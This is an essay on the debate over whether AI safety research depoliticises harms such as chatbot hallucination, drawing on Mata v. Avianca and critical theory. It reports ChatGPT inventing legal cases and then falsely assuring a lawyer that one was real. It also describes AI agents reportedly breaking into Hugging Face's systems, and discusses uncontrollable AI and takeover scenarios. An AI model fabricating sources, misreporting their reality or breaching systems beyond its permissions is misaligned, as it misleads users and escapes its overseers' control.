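# AI safety research as depoliticisation: the dispute over treating hallucination as a technical problem

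## What the charge says and what would count as evidence for it

Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, sometimes produce statements that read well but are false. Researchers call such output "hallucination" and treat it mostly as a defect to measure and reduce. Researchers in AI safety, the field that aims to prevent harm from AI systems, treat many other problems the same way. Critics in philosophy, law and social theory call this approach ideological. They charge that it turns questions about power, truth and responsibility into questions for technicians, and so takes away the public's say over them.

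The charge bundles several claims, which need different kinds of evidence. Pulling them apart requires some idea of what the models do.

### How a language model comes to produce a false sentence

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unbelievable" might split into "un", "believ" and "able". Developers train the model on a large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well, and later refine it using people's judgments of its answers. To generate text, the model takes the user's prompt and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. As *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts it, the model "repeatedly samples the next token". A setting called temperature controls how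 often the program draws a token other than the most likely one.

If a user asks for the capital of France, a language model answers "Paris" because its training text pairs the two so consistently. The education writer Leon Furze gives this example in *What are AI hallucinations?* and adds that the model works the same way when the training text is thin, still producing something fluent. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech demonstrated this by asking a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

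The sampling step does not compare the sentence with the world, so the same procedure produces true and false sentences. Many products now add a comparison by connecting the model to a search engine or a database, which reduces the errors without removing them. Even without that comparison, something inside the model may track truth to some degree. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answer was accurate. But in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, philosophers doubt that the outputs connect to any internal representation of the world at all.

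### The running example: Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the time limit in the treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed precedents holding that an airline's bankruptcy suspends that limit. According to the sanctions opinion by the judge, P. Kevin Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine".

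Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue his side of the point, then asked for case law, then for more cases. ChatGPT supplied decisions with parties, docket numbers and judges. Six of those that reached the court did not exist. One of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", had the docket number of an unrelated case and a judge from a different appeals court on its panel. Schwartz also testified that he had authenticated two of the cases ChatGPT gave him, so real cases were mixed with invented ones. When he asked whether "Varghese" was real, ChatGPT replied that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases.

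A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing in March 2023 without reading any of the cases. Avianca's lawyers soon reported that they could not find the cases. Schwartz and LoDuca stood by them until late May, and in June Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two men and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion. He punished the failure to check the cases and the false statements that followed, but saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. The legal news site Above the Law reported that the court also dismissed Mata's suit.

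### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucination here means language model output that is fluent but false, or unsupported by the source it should follow. The second half of that definition comes from work on summarising and translating, where the model is given a source document. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that puts the approval in 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions, the hallucination is extrinsic, though the addition may well be true and may even be useful.

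Schwartz gave ChatGPT no document to follow, so the old distinction does not fit his case neatly. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for chatbots, adapts the distinction by treating the training data as the source for extrinsic hallucination. Oddly, this means that a model that repeats an error in its training data does not hallucinate in the extrinsic sense.

Any such definition needs a reference truth, the facts or documents an evaluator uses to decide that an output is wrong. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit. Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked for his address, replies that he is fictional and has none. Someone who studies summaries may count that as a hallucination, while someone who studies factual questions may not. The paper's definition therefore includes a reference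 world *W* and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources. Given an input *x*, each claim *c* in the output has a value *T*(*x*, *c*) of true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination relative to *W* and *P* if at least one claim is false. A claim that nobody can check is "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination, whereas the 2022 survey would count it as an extrinsic one. Two careful evaluators could therefore report different rates for the same model.

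The reference truth for "Varghese" was easy to find. The clerk of the appeals court confirmed that no party of that name had appeared there since its electronic records began in 2010. *Beyond Accuracy*, by the legal scholars Li, Yi and Chen (2025), extends the word "hallucination" to a "consensus illusion", in which an answer presents one view of a disputed matter as if everyone shared it. Marking that as an error is harder, because somebody has to decide how much dispute there is.

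### The engineer's questions and the critic's

An engineer who reads the Mata opinion wants to know why the model made up a case instead of abstaining (saying it did not know), how often this happens, and what reduces the rate. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on tests that give no credit for abstaining. They call their remedy "socio-technical" because it requires a research community to change how it scores models. The engineer's questions therefore already extend beyond the model to how researchers evaluate it.

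The critic instead asks who profits when a firm puts a chatbot in front of the public, who has to check the output, who bears the harm when nobody does, and who decides what is true. In Mata, the opposing side and then the court had to do the checking. Castel listed the harms, which included the airline's wasted time and money, the court's lost time, the client's possible loss of a proper argument, and damage to the reputations of judges whose names appeared on invented opinions. OpenAI paid nothing, but the rule Castel applied governs lawyers and parties who submit papers to a court, so the case did not address the maker's responsibility.

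Critics disagree about who the blame shifts to. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), by the Delft researcher Roel Dobbe, responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of risks by 96 experts. Dobbe worries that talk of "unintended harm" can shift responsibility to users for malfunctions that, he argues, developers can foresee and lay users cannot. The philosophers in *Scientific American* worry that words attributing agency to a program shift blame away from both users and programmers.

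### AI safety, ideology and depoliticisation

The dispute is partly about which harms AI safety covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the widest reading: a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. This includes harms involving bias, privacy and concentrated power. They find that researchers often use a narrower definition, limiting the field to catastrophe from future systems or to a branch of safety engineering. Road safety has the same ambiguity. It can mean better brakes, which are a job for the carmaker's engineers, or it can mean lower speed limits and new rules on who pays after a crash, which are outside those engineers' job.

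Dobbe distinguishes reliability from safety. A single part can be reliable, but safety is a property of the whole "sociotechnical" system of machines, people and rules. Aviation copes with imperfect weather forecasts because pilots get fresh measurements and train for surprises. An accurate face-recognition system can do great harm if the wrong people use it. By the same reasoning, an unreliable chatbot would have done little damage in a law office where somebody looked up every case.

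"Ideology" has a neutral sense and a critical one. In the neutral sense, it means any organised body of political belief, such as liberalism or socialism. The critical sense comes from Marx and was taken up by critical theory, the tradition begun by the Frankfurt School between the world wars, which examines how ideas and institutions sustain domination. In this sense, ideology means ideas that help keep a social order in place by making it look natural or neutral. Belief in the divine right of kings, for example, would help keep a king in power even if he and his subjects held it sincerely and nobody intended that effect.

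Depoliticisation means moving a matter out of public dispute and choice, for instance by handing it to experts. In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Rates still help savers at the expense of borrowers, or the reverse, but a committee now sets them instead of ministers. Many people think this is a good arrangement, so calling something depoliticised is not by itself a criticism.

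### Three claims in one charge

The *framing claim* is that the field treats hallucination and safety as purely technical problems in the model that better training, measurement or design would fix. Dobbe makes this claim about the *International AI Safety Report*, whose definition of safety centres on avoiding harmful outputs, though he grants that the report also discusses competition between firms and other non-technical matters. Li and colleagues, who still want models to be more accurate, argue that treating hallucination "solely as a technical flaw" risks missing the social setting in which people produce and interpret information.

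According to the *interest claim*, treating hallucination as a technical problem serves those who build and sell AI systems. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) similarly argues that loaded technical terms raise confidence in AI while "diffusing accountability", and so speed up development without comparable scrutiny.

The *foreclosure claim* is that treating hallucination as a technical problem keeps other questions from being asked. The strong form of the claim is that it prevents those questions, and the weak form is that it makes them less likely. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that talk of AI catastrophe recasts social conflicts as technical problems and favours industry insiders over democratic deliberation. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes expert-led governance as "sidelining" such deliberation, and *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* complains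 that the space for critique "narrows". This wording commits the three papers only to the weak form.

The interest claim and the foreclosure claim both presuppose some technical framing, but neither follows from it, and neither implies the other. A chemist who measures lead in tap water without asking who owns the pipes has a narrow framing, but it may serve nobody's interests, and the results may ruin the water company. Carmakers may gain when road-safety campaigns focus on careless drivers, even while courts and newspapers go on arguing about defective cars. And a question can drop out of a discipline through habit, without benefiting anyone.

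### What evidence would bear on each

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Definitions, papers and budgets that leave out users, owners and rules | Safety institutions that regularly study and fund those subjects |
| Interest | Sellers who gain money or escape costs that a different framing would deny them or impose on them | Sellers who would do as well, or better, under a different framing |
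| Foreclosure, strong | Settings where the technical framing prevails and nobody can get the other questions raised | One clear case of people who accept the framing and raise them anyway |
| Foreclosure, weak | People or institutions that raise the questions less often after meeting the framing | Comparisons that find no such drop |

A field's statements about itself are poor evidence for the framing claim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they apply, from its operative concept, which governs how they classify actual cases. Most safety researchers might endorse a broad definition of safety and still treat work on privacy as outside their field. Using documents as evidence also requires a rule for interpreting them, because the same paper can support opposite readings. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language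 Models* (Cossio, 2025) classifies defamation as a type of model output, which looks like a purely technical framing, but it also devotes a whole chapter to users' trust and biases.

*Why “Hallucination”?*, a Los Angeles Review of Books essay on the word's history, objects to critics who assume that its usefulness to the industry must explain why people adopted it. The interest claim does not need that assumption under the critical sense of ideology, but it does need a comparison with how sellers would fare if everyone described the same errors as, say, defective products.

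Philosophical argument can show that a definition contains a choice of values, and interpretation can show what a text takes for granted, but neither can establish how many researchers share those values or assumptions. A proof that models must sometimes err does not show who gains from selling them, though the choices made in setting up the proof are relevant to the framing claim. Weak foreclosure is a claim about frequency, so testing it calls for studies of what people ask after reading different descriptions of the problem.

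Strong foreclosure may be the easiest claim to refute, depending on whose questions it covers. Judge Castel asked who had a duty to check and who suffered harm, without needing a theory of language models. His opinion is a counterexample if the claim is that the technical framing stops anyone from asking such questions, but it has no bearing on a claim only about what safety researchers ask of one another.

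## The philosophical argument that technical framing is ideological, and the replies

The idea that a technical description can take a matter out of politics is much older than language models. Philosophers developed it in the 1960s when writing about factories and economic policy, and anthropologists later found something similar in foreign aid. Critics of AI safety draw on both bodies of work. The original cases show how much the argument can establish and where it relies on guesswork.

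### How a complaint becomes a case

In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Herbert Marcuse of the Frankfurt School re-examined a well-known study of labour relations at the Western Electric Company's Hawthorne works, then about 25 years old. The researchers had noticed that workers complained in vague, general terms, saying that the washrooms were unsanitary, the job was dangerous or the piece rates were too low. They translated each complaint into a particular, checkable fact. "The washrooms are unsanitary" became a report that a worker had once found dirt in a washbowl, and the company assigned an attendant to the washrooms. Another worker, B, said that his piece rates were too low. In an interview he mentioned that his wife was in hospital and he was worried about the doctor's bills. The researchers concluded that B's real complaint was that his earnings did not cover his current obligations.

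"Wages are too low" is a statement about everyone who earns wages, so paying one man's medical bills does not address it. The translated sentence is only about B, and a company can deal with his situation. Marcuse granted that such translations work and that pleasant working conditions are better than unpleasant ones. He said "Nothing" was wrong with the procedure if one takes the existing society as given, but objected that the method always does.

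Complaints about chatbots are easy to translate in the same way. Suppose somebody reads about *Mata v. Avianca* and complains that firms sell chatbots and leave everyone else to catch the errors. An engineer might restate this as a certain model inventing citations in a certain percentage of legal queries. The new statement is more precise and helps anyone who wants to lower the percentage, but it leaves out who has to catch the errors.

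Marcuse's account has two weaknesses. First, he predicted that B, once someone had taken care of his bills, would decide that wages in general were not too low. That conclusion is what makes a helpful translation political, but he offered no evidence that B or anyone else reached it. Second, he conceded that B may have meant only his own money troubles, yet insisted that B's sentence meant more than B did, which leaves the critic to decide what a complaint is really about.

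Later in the book Marcuse made a broader claim about science and technology as such, arguing that modern science describes nature as material without purposes of its own, which people can measure and control. He accepted that a computer can serve a capitalist or a socialist administration equally well. But he thought this neutrality had political consequences, because a method with no ends of its own serves the ends of whatever society uses it.

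Jürgen Habermas, a younger member of the same school, applied the idea to government in *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968), and summarised its themes in a lecture that year, *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*. He separated technical questions, which ask how best to reach a given goal, from practical ones, which ask what norms people should live by. His example was economic management. Since the late nineteenth century, governments had increasingly intervened to keep capitalist economies stable. Politics came to consist largely of fixing malfunctions and avoiding risks to the system, which experts can do without public discussion.

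Habermas thought that this style of government needs an uninvolved public, since open debate might lead people to question the system itself, including why private owners should direct investment. Citizens receive income and leisure in return for staying out of that debate. They accept this because growth seems to depend on scientific progress, which seems to determine its own tasks. He called this outlook a "glassy background ideology" and considered it harder to resist than older ideologies, which at least offered an idea of a just society.

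Habermas's distinction applies well to AI. How to make a model invent fewer citations is a technical question, and who should pay when an invented one gets through is a practical question. Technology itself may not belong entirely on the technical side, and the philosopher Andrew Feenberg accused Habermas of depoliticising it by putting it there. Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, replies that the theory leaves room for a critique of technology if one distinguishes actual technologies from technique, the general logic of fitting means to ends.

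### Machines and aid projects

Langdon Winner, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), argued that a design can settle a political question before anyone uses the thing. By politics he meant arrangements of power and authority among people. His most famous example, and his shakiest, is a set of about two hundred overpasses on Long Island. Robert Moses, who built much of New York's road network, had them made too low for buses. Winner said this kept poor and Black residents, who relied on public transport, away from the park at Jones Beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed this history in a 1999 paper. According to Orange Pill Wiki's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, he argued that the restrictions on public transport along the parkways were more complicated than Winner claimed.

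The argument also holds without the Moses example. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines in his Chicago reaper factory for an estimated $500,000. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. By then unskilled workers had replaced the skilled men who had organised the union, and the union no longer existed.

McCormick acted deliberately, but as far as Winner knew, nobody had accused the makers of the tomato harvester of plotting, which makes the harvester a more useful example for thinking about AI. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine from the late 1940s onwards, and it cut the cost of harvesting by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use one. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973,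 and by the end of the decade an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. In Winner's view, decades of agricultural research had favoured large producers so consistently that a good piece of engineering was bound to favour them too.

Anthropologists studied the experts' descriptions as well as their machines. James Ferguson's *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990) is a study of a rural development project in Thaba-Tseka, a mountain district of Lesotho, which the World Bank and Canada began to fund in the 1970s. Rural families in Lesotho lived largely on the wages of men who worked in the mines of apartheid South Africa, but the planners described the country as an isolated peasant economy short of roads, markets and farming knowledge. An aid agency can build roads and improve livestock, but it can do little about another country's labour system, so the planners attributed poverty to causes they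 could address. The project did little for farming, but it left a road and new government offices, which extended the state's reach into the district. Ferguson argued that the project could produce this result without anyone intending it.

In *The Will to Improve* (2007), Tania Murray Li calls the general practice "rendering technical". Experts draw a boundary around a problem, describe it in terms of the interventions they can offer, and leave out the relations of ownership and power that produced it. Li worked in the highlands of Sulawesi in Indonesia, where programmes around a national park offered villagers training and new livelihoods. For many villagers, the problem was that they had lost their land, and in 2001 a group of farmers occupied part of the park. Li concluded from such episodes that experts who try to close off political questions often fail, so her account supports only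 the weak form of the foreclosure claim.

Political scientists describe depoliticisation as something more deliberate. For Peter Burnham, writing about the British governments of the 1990s, it is a way of governing in which ministers distance themselves from an unpopular decision while keeping considerable influence over it. Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller distinguish three tactics. A government can hand a decision to an agency, as Britain did with interest rates, bind itself to a rule and then cite it, or persuade people that no alternative exists, for example by presenting globalisation as a force that no state can resist. Colin Hay adds a scale on which a matter can move from government to the wider public sphere, then into private life, and finally into the realm of necessity, where people treat it as fate and stop deliberating about it. On this account, a decision handed to experts is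 still political, and a later government can take it back.

### The argument as it applies to AI safety

Put together, these writers supply an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. How much harm an AI system does, and to whom, depends partly on who owns it, who uses it and who must answer for it. People with conflicting interests disagree about these arrangements.
2. AI safety research mostly treats the harm as a property of models that better training, measurement or design would fix.
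3. When experts treat an arrangement as the fixed background to a technical problem, fewer people challenge it.
4. When fewer people challenge the present arrangements, the firms that build and sell AI keep their power and avoid costs.

The argument's conclusion is that the technical framing of AI safety is ideological in the critical sense, because it helps keep a social order in place by making that order look natural or neutral.

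Hardly anyone in the debate denies the first premise. The second is the framing claim, which readers can check against the field's documents. The argument depends most on the third, because without it an incomplete description has no political effect. The fourth, the interest claim, is plausible wherever the present arrangements suit the sellers.

The classic cases give the third premise less support than they seem to. At Hawthorne, the company that paid for the interviews also set the wages, and in Lesotho, the agencies that wrote the description also controlled the money. AI safety researchers do not control the courts, newspapers or legislatures, so questions they omit can still come up there.

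Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix make a current version of the argument in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* They start from the sociology of moral panics, in which newspapers and politicians inflate a threat and blame it on a marginal group. They argue that AI inverts this pattern, because the people raising the alarm include the chief executives and investors of the companies that make the product. Warning that a technology could destroy civilisation also advertises its power. The public then argues about whether a future system might escape human control and overlooks questions about electricity, water, working conditions and data ownership. They call this "symptomatic reductionism", meaning the treatment of a social conflict's most visible symptom as the whole conflict. The conflict then looks like a system design problem, which people at the companies are best placed to solve.

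They apply this argument to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents developed by OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. They argue that calling the agents "rogue" presented a company's security failure as an unpredictable quirk of behaviour. They also warn that licences and compliance rules written with catastrophe in mind may favour the established laboratories, which can afford them, depending on how governments design the rules.

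Only part of this applies to hallucination. Companies don't advertise chatbots by saying that they invent court cases, so the idea that alarm works as marketing explains little about Mata. The claim that a social conflict is being recast as a design problem might still apply. Even on the topic they chose, however, Luccioni and LaCroix report facts that fit poorly with their claim of displacement. They note that New York State, Thailand and several cities have temporarily halted the construction of data centres, and that opposition to these centres was among the most bipartisan issues in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Those disputes are about land, power and water, and they grew while warnings of catastrophe were at their loudest. There might have been even more of them without the warnings, a possibility that can be examined with experiments on distraction but not by reading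 headlines.

### Useful beliefs and the need for a mechanism

Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that any finding in safety research is false. A company that sells nicotine patches profits from the belief that smoking causes cancer, but that belief is true. Kalai and colleagues showed a model giving three wrong dates for one man's birthday, and those dates were wrong whether or not the demonstration helped OpenAI.

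The critics' best answer is to agree. Marcuse never denied that B had medical bills. He and Habermas considered a further belief false, namely that adjusting particulars within the existing arrangements is all there is to do. This answer works, but a critic who gives it cannot use the charge of ideology as a reason to doubt a measurement, and has to show that people hold the further belief.

The claim "it serves power" raises a different difficulty, which divided Marxists. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended functional explanations, which explain a thing by its effects, such as the claim that a society has certain laws because they stabilise its economy. Jon Elster objected that an effect cannot explain its own cause unless something connects them. In biology, natural selection connects them, because animals with a useful trait leave more offspring.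 In social life, the connection has to be an intention or some feedback by which the benefit keeps the practice going. Cohen replied that one can have good evidence for a functional explanation before knowing the mechanism, as naturalists did before Darwin. But the evidence would have to be a regular pattern in which the practice tends to appear where it would be useful and not elsewhere.

A critic can avoid this dispute by claiming only that technical framing protects the sellers, which is enough to make it "ideology" in the critical sense. A critic who also claims that the framing prevails *because* it protects the sellers must show either Cohen's pattern or one of Elster's mechanisms.

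One possible mechanism is intention, which explains McCormick's machines and which Luccioni and LaCroix rely on when they write that industry elites cultivate alarm. Intention is hard to prove, since an executive who profits from a warning may also believe it. Another is professional habit, which requires no bad faith. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* recommends a paper by Andrew Selbst and colleagues on five "traps" that even well-intentioned computer scientists fall into. They do so because methods that work well in software, such as abstraction, strip away the social setting of a decision. Habit can explain why a framing persists, but not why it would favour the sellers.

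Money could explain both, if funding and hiring favour some kinds of work over others. &&&'s *The Questions Concerning the Ethics of AI* (2026), a Marxist essay by an editor of a philosophy of technology journal, describes young philosophers who think it "smart" to publish on AI ethics because jobs and grants may follow. The editor admits that the evidence is anecdotal, but this is the most promising of the three explanations because researchers can count grants and job advertisements to see which kinds of work they reward.

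### Whether anything could count against the charge

Karl Popper complained that Marxists and psychoanalysts could fit any event into their theories, so that no event ever tested them. The charge that AI safety research is ideological is open to the same objection. Researchers who ignore power are called ideological, but if they set up a programme on "societal impacts", a determined critic can call that a more presentable form of the same ideology.

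&&& argues that the three leading questions of AI ethics, which concern alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values), fairness and accountability, all take capitalism for granted. This includes accountability, even though it asks who must answer for a harm and before what authority, because law itself, it says, grows out of the capitalist economy. No court can therefore stand outside that economy, and only "the court of history" can pass judgment. On that view, we can learn nothing from Judge Castel's opinion in Mata, and would learn nothing from a judgment that made OpenAI pay.

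The same essay contains a usable test, which is whether a problem would disappear if society owned the means of production collectively. In the author's view, the problem of fair hiring algorithms would no longer arise in its current form, because people would not compete for wages. The result for hallucination is more mixed. A publicly owned model that learns to predict tokens from thin data would still produce wrong birthdays, but the pressure to release it early might change, and so might who is harmed by its errors. The test therefore separates the part of the problem that depends on the economic order from the part that does not. The author applies it less evenly to alignment, concluding that the only real question is whether AI serves the interests of socialism, although a socialist government would also need to know whether its system follows instructions.

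The charge of depoliticisation also becomes immune to evidence if both the absence and the presence of public debate count as depoliticisation. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) addresses this problem. Political scientists usually call an issue politicised when it is prominent, when more people join the argument and when opinions polarise, and by that standard AI is thoroughly politicised. The paper examines 31 texts on AI, mostly by well-known technology commentators in the year after ChatGPT appeared. It concludes that the debate is growing in a form that limits democratic control, for instance because commentators ascribe agency to machines and hide the people who build them. This claim is more careful than saying that nobody talks about AI, but testing it would require finding out whether the debate changes who makes the decisions, which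 a close reading of 31 texts cannot do.

### Specialists and the social model

When farmworkers' lawyers sued the University of California over the tomato harvester, the university answered that their argument would end all research with any possible practical use. Safety researchers can similarly reply that no one can study everything, and that someone who works on invented citations is not denying that liability law exists.

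*Risk of What* makes this reply from within safety engineering. It supports extending the field beyond physical injury to psychological harm, but not to systemic harms. It argues that covering these would mean "problematically overextending the boundaries of safety engineering" and that existing methods for identifying and rating risks could not handle them. Engineers may have no definition of a failed democracy comparable to their definition of a failed bridge.

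Critics have two good answers. The first is that narrow expertise can fail even on technical problems. The Edinburgh Futures Institute notes that engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, so women die in crashes at much higher rates than men. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, often missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients during the COVID pandemic. A defender could rightly say that better technical work would fix these failures, but engineers first had to ask whose bodies they were measuring.

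The other answer is that a division of labour requires somebody to do the other half. *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. If that is the general pattern, it is a poor excuse for technical researchers to say that somebody else is working on those harms. Roel Dobbe, writing for the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, goes further and calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. He argues that safety is a property of the whole system. If so, nobody can achieve it by working on the model alone.

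Some of the strongest support for the critics comes from inside the field. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who has spent some fifteen years discussing existential risk, argued in 2024 that no technical advance in safety or alignment is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. For example, companies almost immediately adopt methods for making a system do what its user wants, because an obedient model is a better product and a better tool for their own programmers. Safety research therefore tends to speed up AI development, and an obedient system can also help someone build a dangerous one. Critch concluded that researchers need an explicit model of the society into which they release their ideas.

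Critch's argument explains concretely what the philosophers left vague, which is how work done in good faith ends up benefiting the sellers without a plot or a hidden function. But Critch did not accuse anyone of ideology, and he was not opposed to everything the companies did. He was glad that OpenAI had released GPT-4 to the public quickly, because people could then get used to what was coming, and he allowed that faster progress might sometimes be safer. His argument also does not support the third premise, because a researcher with no social model may do harm by accident without making anyone else less likely to ask political questions.

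Several readers who replied to Critch defended the division of labour. One thought he had set up a straw man, since most researchers believe only that their work is likely to help under present conditions, not that it must help under all conditions. Another argued that if uncontrollable AI is a much bigger threat than AI that obeys the wrong people, it makes sense to work on obedience first and address how AI is used later.

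### Dangers that any society would face

That second reader's point leads to what may be the hardest reply for the critics to answer, which is that some problems would be urgent whoever held power. A bridge that cannot carry its load will fall under any government, and it would be strange to delay the repair until people had agreed on who should own bridges. Another of Critch's respondents applied this argument to AI, saying that almost nothing people could do with a controllable system would be as bad as what an uncontrollable superintelligence would do. The same respondent did not think control was enough, and expected most futures with controllable AI to end terribly too, with a handful of people using it to rule over everyone else.

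David Krueger, another safety researcher, explains in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* why he thinks alignment "isn't good enough". He argues that AI systems that follow their developers' wishes lead to an extreme concentration of power, while the result of systems following each user's wishes may be closer to anarchy. He also describes a "ditch of danger" that appears as alignment improves. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it is not useful, but a better aligned system becomes useful well before it becomes trustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it is then enormous. Something similar could happen with hallucination, since a lawyer who checks every citation from a chatbot that is wrong half the time may stop checking when it is wrong once in two hundred.

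The critics can therefore accept the urgency and still dispute what follows from it. A technical problem may be real under any politics, but deciding when a partial solution is good enough to sell is still political. *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political*, on the AI safety blog aisig, takes this position. It accepts that technical safeguards have a large effect but considers them short-term solutions. It argues that defining "safe" means choosing between goods such as efficiency and privacy, and that those affected should have a say in the choice. This is a sensible division, but it gives up much of the original charge. If both technical and political work are necessary, the critics are objecting to the lack of political work and no longer to the technical framing itself.

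### The critics' own dispute over hype

Much popular criticism of AI shows that the products do not do what the advertising promises. Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, who wrote the book *Why We Fear AI*, consider this approach a mistake. In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, they define hype as a promise that a tool can do something it cannot. Calling a product hype is therefore a technical claim about its performance, and a critic who stops there has accepted the engineer's question of whether the tool works. Blix and Glimmer want to ask whom the technology is useful for, and what for.

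Blix and Glimmer's best example is the "Catch and Revoke" programme, in which the US State Department uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech it dislikes. The software is bound to flag some of the wrong people. If the aim is to frighten people into silence, they argue, these errors help, because nobody can be sure of being safe. Pointing to the error rate to expose hype would miss this, and a more accurate system would still threaten free speech. They argue similarly that an employer can use a mediocre program to hold down pay, just as cheap furniture took over much of the market without being as good as what it replaced, and that workers face the program's sales pitch more as a threat than as an advertisement.

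This argument applies to other critics as well as to engineers. Luccioni and LaCroix describe warnings of catastrophe as "sophisticated marketing hype". The version of the essay on Blix's website lists "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the habits that fall short. The version in the magazine Liberal Currents omits that phrase and is gentler in other ways. The website version describes pushing back against hype as "often largely orthogonal" to the most pressing issues, while the magazine version describes it as important but "rarely sufficient".

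The softer wording is easier to defend, because errors do matter to the people they affect. Mata's lawyers would have been better off with a program that invented nothing, and so would the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. Blix and Glimmer make a sweeping technical claim of their own when they write that language models are "by design, incapable of not bullshitting", on the grounds that a model cannot tell its text from the world. Their political argument does not depend on this claim. If AI can depress wages while it is mediocre, it can presumably do so while it is good, and the government could still use a surveillance system that never made a mistake to choose whom to deport.

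## What critical theorists read in a model's false and true sentences

Blix and Glimmer want critics to spend less time on whether chatbots work. Other critics, mostly philosophers and media theorists, study chatbots' errors closely, but interpret them instead of counting them. Their method, symptomatic reading, treats an error as evidence about the system that produced it.

This kind of reading follows Sigmund Freud's work on dreams, which the Slovenian philosopher Alenka Zupančič sets out in *Freud, the Unconscious and Artificial Intelligence* before she turns to ChatGPT. Patients remember their dreams badly and distort them further when they retell them. This did not worry Freud, because he thought the dream was already a distorted version of unconscious thoughts, and he used the distortions as evidence. He asked patients to say whatever came to mind about each part of the dream, then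 went back and forth over their answers, looking for what recurred, rather than relying on a dictionary of symbols.

A symptomatic reader of *Mata v. Avianca* would ask why the invented precedent took the form it did. On this reading, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" resembled a real case because the model had learned from its training text what a precedent looks like. It supported Mata because Schwartz had asked for cases on his side, and it reached him because a company had released a product that answers almost any question. The reading is plausible, but Freud could follow up on an interpretation by questioning the dreamer. The nearest equivalent with a language model is to run the same prompt many times and see what recurs, which few of these critics do.

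### A machine with a missing screw

Most psychoanalytic writing about chatbots follows Jacques Lacan, the French analyst who rebuilt Freud's theory around language. Lacan held that the unconscious is structured like a language, so his followers naturally took an interest in language models. Zupančič asks whether the people who put so much human writing into these models also put in the unconscious at work in it.

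Her answer depends on what Lacan meant by a "subject". In his view, language is always incomplete, and a subject arises where somebody runs up against the gap and has to deal with it. This subject is not an author who stands behind speech and controls it. Zupančič illustrates the idea with Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times*, in which a factory straps Chaplin into a machine for feeding workers and the machine malfunctions. For Zupančič, the subject is the worker in the straps, because the machine's fault comes to light through him. The subject is not the machine, though a missing screw may seem to have given it a will of its own.

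On this account, a language model has the missing screw but nobody in the straps. Zupančič suggests that hallucinations may be how the missing screw shows, and may be "a constitutive feature" of this kind of intelligence rather than a flaw in it. A constitutive feature is part of what makes a thing what it is, as losing tickets are part of a lottery. Engineers make a similar point in different terms when they say that the same sampling procedure produces both true and false sentences.

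Unlike the engineers, Zupančič thinks the model's hallucinations are less of a problem than its lack of any relation to its own limits. She once asked ChatGPT to make up a dream based on Freud's theory. It described dim corridors and staircases, then added an analysis she hadn't asked for, based on ready-made symbols. When she objected that Freud left the associations to the patient, ChatGPT agreed at once and offered a different analysis. A person corrected like this might wonder what she really wanted, a question Lacan expressed with the Italian phrase *Che vuoi?* ("What do you want?"). Zupančič doubts that ChatGPT wonders this. She compares its replies to free associations that the words of the prompt set off.

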